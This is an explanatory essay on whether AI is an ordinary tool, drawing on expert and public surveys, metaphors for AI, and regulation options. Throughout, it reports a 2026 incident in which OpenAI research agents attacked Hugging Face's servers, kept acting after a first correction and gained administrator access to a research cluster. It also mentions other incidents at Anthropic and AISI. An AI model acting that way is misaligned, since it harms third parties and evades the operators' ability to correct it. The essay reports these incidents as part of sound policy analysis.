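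The attack also damages the no-wants argument, though not in the way Hinton's story suggests. None of these cases shows an AI system with an intrinsic goal, and agents that volunteer to end their own runs are poor evidence of a will to live. But hundreds of agents acted against a company that had done nothing to them, and a functional goal of passing a test was enough to lead them to do it. If "wants" in the argument's first premise means having an intrinsic goal, the premise is false. The attack damages the data argument too, since no person stood between the agents' output and Hugging Face's servers.

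A defender can still hold the weak conclusion, that AI brings no new kind of danger, by calling the July attack an accident, since nobody at OpenAI intended it and careless choices made it possible. The attack was not a lasting loss of control, because OpenAI stopped the agents. The incidents at Anthropic and AISI were not lasting losses of control either. The July attack came closest, because the agents kept acting against their operators' intentions after a first attempt to correct them. On 19 July, the day OpenAI began to stop them, they had gained administrator access to one of its research clusters.

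## How the dispute bears on public concern

Before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, many AI experts accepted premises that the attack later undermined. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Field surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and about one in ten replied. Participants rated their agreement with nine statements based on objections that AI researchers had raised in earlier interviews.

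Two of the statements are close to premises of the comparison. About 37% of participants agreed that future AIs will be "tools without their own goals or drives" (the no-wants argument), and 35% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly (the tool argument). Participants who agreed with one statement tended to agree with the other, and to think that others overstate the risk of catastrophe. Field calls this combination of beliefs the view of AI as a controllable tool. The opposing view, of AI as an uncontrollable agent, combines the beliefs that advanced AI will develop a drive to preserve itself and that technical researchers should worry about catastrophe.

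These beliefs don't have to go together. Someone could think AI will have no goals and still doubt that anyone could stop it, as with a virus that escapes from a laboratory. Field suggests that the beliefs cluster because experts start from different ideas of what AI is. But the clusters are only tendencies. Overall, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that these risks are generally overstated, so at least 20% agreed with both.

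Field also asked how well participants knew some terms from AI safety research. Only 21% knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Of those who knew it, 29% thought that future AIs would be tools without goals, compared with 41% of the others. There was a larger gap for scalable oversight, the study of how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Of the participants who knew this term, 15% thought people could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

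Field concludes that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research. But 21% of the 111 respondents is about 23 people, and 29% of those is about 7. At 41% it would have been 9 or 10, a difference of only two or three people. The sample also included about ten professional safety researchers, who know safety terms because of their jobs. Most of them came from the fellowship programme Field used to run the survey, and they may account for much of the pattern.

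Even a strong link would not show which view is right. People who know many astrological terms are probably more likely to believe in astrology, because believers are the ones who study it. Similarly, someone who already worries about AI has more reason to read about instrumental convergence. The most concerned participants also knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning, but that does not show they are wrong either.

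In the last part of the survey, each participant read one of four texts, including a warning by Russell and a news article that did not mention existential risk. Participants' opinions hardly changed, and Field could not show that any of the texts had an effect. Only 87 people reached this part, so the survey could have missed a small effect.

### What the public worries about

Surveys of the public usually ask about AI in general. For *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), Pew Research Center asked 3,488 American adults in late June 2026 whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Some 52% were more concerned and 9% more excited. The share who were more concerned rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and has barely changed since. Because the question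 is about daily life, people may have been thinking of jobs or chatbots rather than a machine that escapes human control. In the same survey, 71% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years.

Pollsters began asking more directly about extinction in September, when it was in the news. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, had resigned from Anthropic and posted on X that Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, were "gambling with our lives." He said the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. According to the British magazine Prospect, his colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within ten years at more than 10%, and Hinton told the BBC that this estimate was "not unreasonable."

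The research firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults for the news site Politico from 13 to 15 September. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Together, these answers suggest that 63% of Americans take extinction seriously. In an October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, 33% saw a high risk of extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. This is close to the 37% of Public First's participants who chose one of the two strongest answers.

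Extinction came last among the AI risks in the October poll. People were much more likely to see a high risk of AI hacking secure computers (73%), eliminating many jobs (65%) or leaving people unable to make their own decisions (62%). A typical worried American may therefore be thinking of something much less dramatic than Coxon's warning.

Coxon's resignation also doesn't seem to have changed opinion much, at least at first. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 39% of Americans said AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August. This was the highest figure since Reuters and Ipsos began asking in March, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. But the poll had only 1,277 participants, so the three-point rise could be due to chance.

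Most of these polls are American. In a Russian online survey of 1,800 adults from 3 to 6 November, 59% thought fears that AI could escape human control were definitely or probably justified, and 31% thought they were exaggerated, according to Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026). Age does not seem to have the same effect everywhere. Older Russians were more worried than younger ones, whereas in the American poll in October people under 30 were the most likely to call AI bad for society.

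### The words people use for AI

Gallup's *AI*, a report on a 2025 survey, includes the poll question closest to the comparison. Participants had to choose between two descriptions of AI. Some 49% chose "just the latest in a long line of technological advancements" that people will learn to use to improve their lives. Another 49% said that AI was very different from earlier technologies and a threat to humans and society. Neither answer suits people who think AI is an ordinary technology that will do a lot of harm, as cars do, or people who think it is a completely new kind of thing that will do good.

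Between May 2023 and August 2024, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues asked nearly 13,000 Americans to complete the phrase "AI is like" in their own words, and sorted the usable answers into 20 groups (*From tools to thieves*, 2025). Tools made up about 10% of the answers, a group that included calculators, car engines and hammers as well as appliances. Brains were about as common, followed by search engines (9%) and assistants and robots (8% each). Few people, then, seem to think first of a household appliance when asked what AI is like.

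Cheng and colleagues also used language models to score how humanlike, warm and competent each answer made AI seem. Over the period of the study, the share of humanlike answers rose by 34% and the average warmth by 41%, while competence fell by 8%. People whose answers made AI seem warm or competent tended to trust it more. So did those who compared AI to a god or a brain, while those who compared it to a thief tended to trust it less.

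These links are modest. How often people used AI, their age, gender and ethnicity, and the date of the survey together explained 12% of the variation in trust. Adding the metaphors and their scores raised this to 21%. The survey also can't show whether a metaphor makes people trust AI or people who already trust it choose a friendlier metaphor.

Cheng and colleagues worry that people trust AI too much, so they think it may be more accurate to call it a tool than a genie or a god. Andreessen compares AI to a toaster because he thinks people fear it too much. Comparing AI to a tool could therefore make people less afraid of a takeover and less willing to believe everything a chatbot writes.

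There is some evidence that metaphors can change opinions. In experiments that Cheng and colleagues describe, people who read about crime as a virus infecting a city were more likely to support rehabilitation, while those who read about it as a beast were more inclined towards punishment, though at least one attempt to repeat this result failed. No published experiment seems to have tested the comparison between AI and household appliances. Researchers could randomly assign some people to read it, then ask everyone how dangerous they think AI is and which decisions they would let it make. Until then, claims that the comparison calms the public or makes people complacent are guesses.

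### Explanations of fear and of reassurance

Defenders of the comparison often say that people fear AI because they imagine a mind inside it. The psychologist Iris Berent explained this idea in detail in a 2020 Los Angeles Times article, *The real reason we’re afraid of robots*. In her account, people expect an object to move only when something pushes it, so a ball that started rolling by itself would astonish them. They expect a person to move because of beliefs and desires, as when a man gets up from the sofa and walks to the fridge. A robot vacuum fits neither expectation, because it is an object that acts on information.

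Berent thinks people resolve this conflict by crediting the machine with a mind, and then begin to see it as a possible rebel instead of a servant. She notes that the fear is much older than computers. In Jewish legend, a clay figure called the golem comes to life and rebels, and Frankenstein's monster also turns on its maker. She accepts that none of this proves a robot rebellion impossible.

Films may also supply the images people use to talk about AI, even when they have a more practical reason for concern. Ron Theusch, a truck driver from Minnesota, mentioned *The Terminator* when the Associated Press interviewed him about a poll in October 2026. But its article *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* reports that his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks.

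The findings of Cheng and colleagues do not fit Berent's explanation very well. Humanlike descriptions of AI tended to be warmer than others, although the link between individual answers was weak. If seeing a mind in AI usually made people afraid of it, humanlike descriptions would more likely be colder. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, says that humanlike language may make speculative dangers more vivid, but that researchers still need to find out whether it does.

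Berent also argued that AI was too weak to rebel, citing the way Siri, Apple's voice assistant, listed nearby McDonald's restaurants when someone asked for restaurants that were not McDonald's. The observation was reasonable in 2020, but it has little bearing on agents that can break into another company's servers.

Prospect also objects to who gets to explain AI to the public. Its essay on Coxon's resignation says journalists accepted his and Hubinger's claims on the assumption that people who build the technology must know best. The essay quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who laments "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle." According to the essay, industry insiders get a respectful hearing whether they promise wonders or predict disaster, while outside critics are ignored or labelled sceptics. It adds that the two kinds of insider differ less than they seem to, since both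 say AI is immensely powerful.

This is a fair criticism of the weight people give Hubinger's estimate. Someone who works at an AI company may know things about its models that outsiders don't, but that doesn't make them an expert on human extinction, and nobody has a good way to check a figure of 10%. The criticism is weaker against the evidence from 2026. Hugging Face reported the attack on its own servers before OpenAI knew who was responsible, so nobody has to trust Coxon or OpenAI to believe it happened.

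People who worry about AI say that others are calm because they are familiar with it, as people once were with asbestos and leaded petrol. Gallup found that 71% of people who used generative AI every day called AI just the latest technology, compared with 35% of those who never used it. But people who think AI is a threat may avoid using it, so comfort with AI may lead to daily use rather than result from it.

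Later evidence suggests that familiarity with AI does not always reassure people. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who considered themselves knowledgeable about AI rose from 64% in 2024 to 70% in 2026. The share who thought it did more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026. Among people under 30, it was 47%, although that age group used generative AI the most in Gallup's 2025 survey.

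People can also use something without trusting it much. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that 27% of Americans use AI every day, but fewer than one in ten would let it decide on hiring, loans or parole without human supervision. These users may regard AI as a tool without believing it is safe to leave unsupervised.

Neither explanation says whether AI is dangerous. As with earlier technologies, people can fear something safe or trust something harmful.

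### Dangers that need no takeover

Berent and the essay in Prospect both reject fears of a machine takeover, but neither concludes that AI is safe. Berent wants governments to regulate it "aggressively" because of the dangers to privacy, security, democracy and the economy. The Prospect essay lists misleading or worthless material online, theft of creative work, lost jobs, and the heavy energy use of data centres. Its particular concern is how much power a society infatuated with AI gives to the companies that make it.

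For critics like these, calling AI a machine is a way to hold its makers responsible. If an insurance company's program wrongly refuses a claim, they want people to ask who bought the program, who tested it and who profits from the refusal. Saying "the AI decided" can hide those people. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* describes how organisations may exaggerate the independence of their AI systems and so obscure the human decisions behind them, and how users may trust a system too much because it seems like a person.

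Some of these critics think that warnings about extinction make matters worse. Jack Stilgoe, a science policy expert at University College London quoted in Prospect, writes that if governments build their rules around "a future fantasy", they will neglect the technology that already exists. Others add that such warnings advertise AI as an almost magical product and attract investment. Swoboda and colleagues doubt this last claim, because the success of ChatGPT could explain both the investment and the increase in worry.

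Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings about existential risk distract people from AI's present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, others read headlines about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about benefits, and a control group read none. All then rated various risks.

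The headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently make people less worried about present harms, which participants in every group considered more likely than catastrophe. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this difference just missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. There was no such drop in the third and largest experiment.

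This is good evidence against the idea that worrying about one danger makes people worry less about the other. The essay *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) asks why people shouldn't care about both, and they seem able to. But Stilgoe is mainly concerned about governments. A parliamentary committee that spends all its hearings on extinction has no time left for bias. Hoes and Gilardi did not study how institutions divide their time and money.

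### Rules for products and limits on agents

The comparison matters to lawmakers because it suggests which existing rules they should copy. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas, who surveyed 55 analogies for AI in a 2023 review, argues that the choice of analogy can influence how the law treats a new technology. If advanced AI is like a microwave oven, the usual approach to products should be enough. A regulator sets a standard, such as the limit on leaking radiation, and companies test their products against it. If a product is faulty, the maker must recall it and compensate anyone it injured.

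Liability gives companies a reason to be careful, but only up to the amount they can pay. Suppose a company worth £10 billion builds an AI system with a 1% chance of causing £5 trillion of damage. The expected damage is £50 billion, but the company can lose only what it owns, so its own expected loss is 1% of £10 billion, or £100 million. The threat of lawsuits would therefore justify spending up to £100 million on preventing the disaster, far less than the danger to everyone else would justify.

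Product rules also tend to apply when a company sells something. A safety standard for AI products on the market would not have covered the unreleased research model that carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face, although Hugging Face might still have been able to claim compensation.

People who think an AI agent could permanently escape correction want limits that apply before anyone builds one. A government could forbid companies to train systems above a certain level of ability until independent inspectors had approved the safeguards, or ban such systems altogether. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a bill to ban developing artificial superintelligence. President Trump rejected the idea because he wanted America to lead the AI race. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had called for slower development, and according to The Blaze, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk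 agreed with him.

The dispute did not divide neatly along party lines. Steve Bannon, a close ally of Trump, called for federal action, as Sanders had. Trump called the warnings about AI a "hoax". In late September he met technology executives at the White House and said they had signed a "constitution" to police themselves. His argument about leading the AI race doesn't depend on comparing AI to ordinary machines, because someone who thinks AI is very dangerous can still want their own country to have it first. Calling the warnings a hoax comes closer to saying AI is no special danger.

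Polls give some support to both kinds of rule. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% of Americans thought slowing AI development would be good and 13% thought it would be bad. Public First found 48% in favour of a pause and 31% against. A mid-September YouGov poll for CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that very few people wanted to stop AI completely, partly because most thought the United States had to compete with China. Most participants worried that AI would harm people by acting on its own, and an even larger share worried that people would use it to harm others.

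According to the Associated Press, about eight in ten Americans say it is extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control, but that figure does not show which rules they would choose. Someone who thinks of AI as a tool could want the government to require companies to install a reliable off switch, while someone who thinks of it as an agent could want the government to stop companies from building AI.

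Lawmakers can look to rules for things other than microwaves. A medicine wants nothing, but its maker has to show that it is safe and effective before selling it, and this kind of rule kept thalidomide off the American market. A virus has no intentions either, but laboratories in many countries need permission to work with the most dangerous ones, even if they never intend to sell anything. Governments impose these controls because a mistake could be impossible to undo. A person could therefore accept every premise of the argument that AI is safe because it wants nothing, and still support limits on building some AI systems.

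A government could set such limits so low that they block useful medical research, or so high that they fail to prevent the disaster they are meant to prevent. Inspectors would also need to measure how capable a system is, or predict it before training begins. METR already has trouble measuring the most capable agents.
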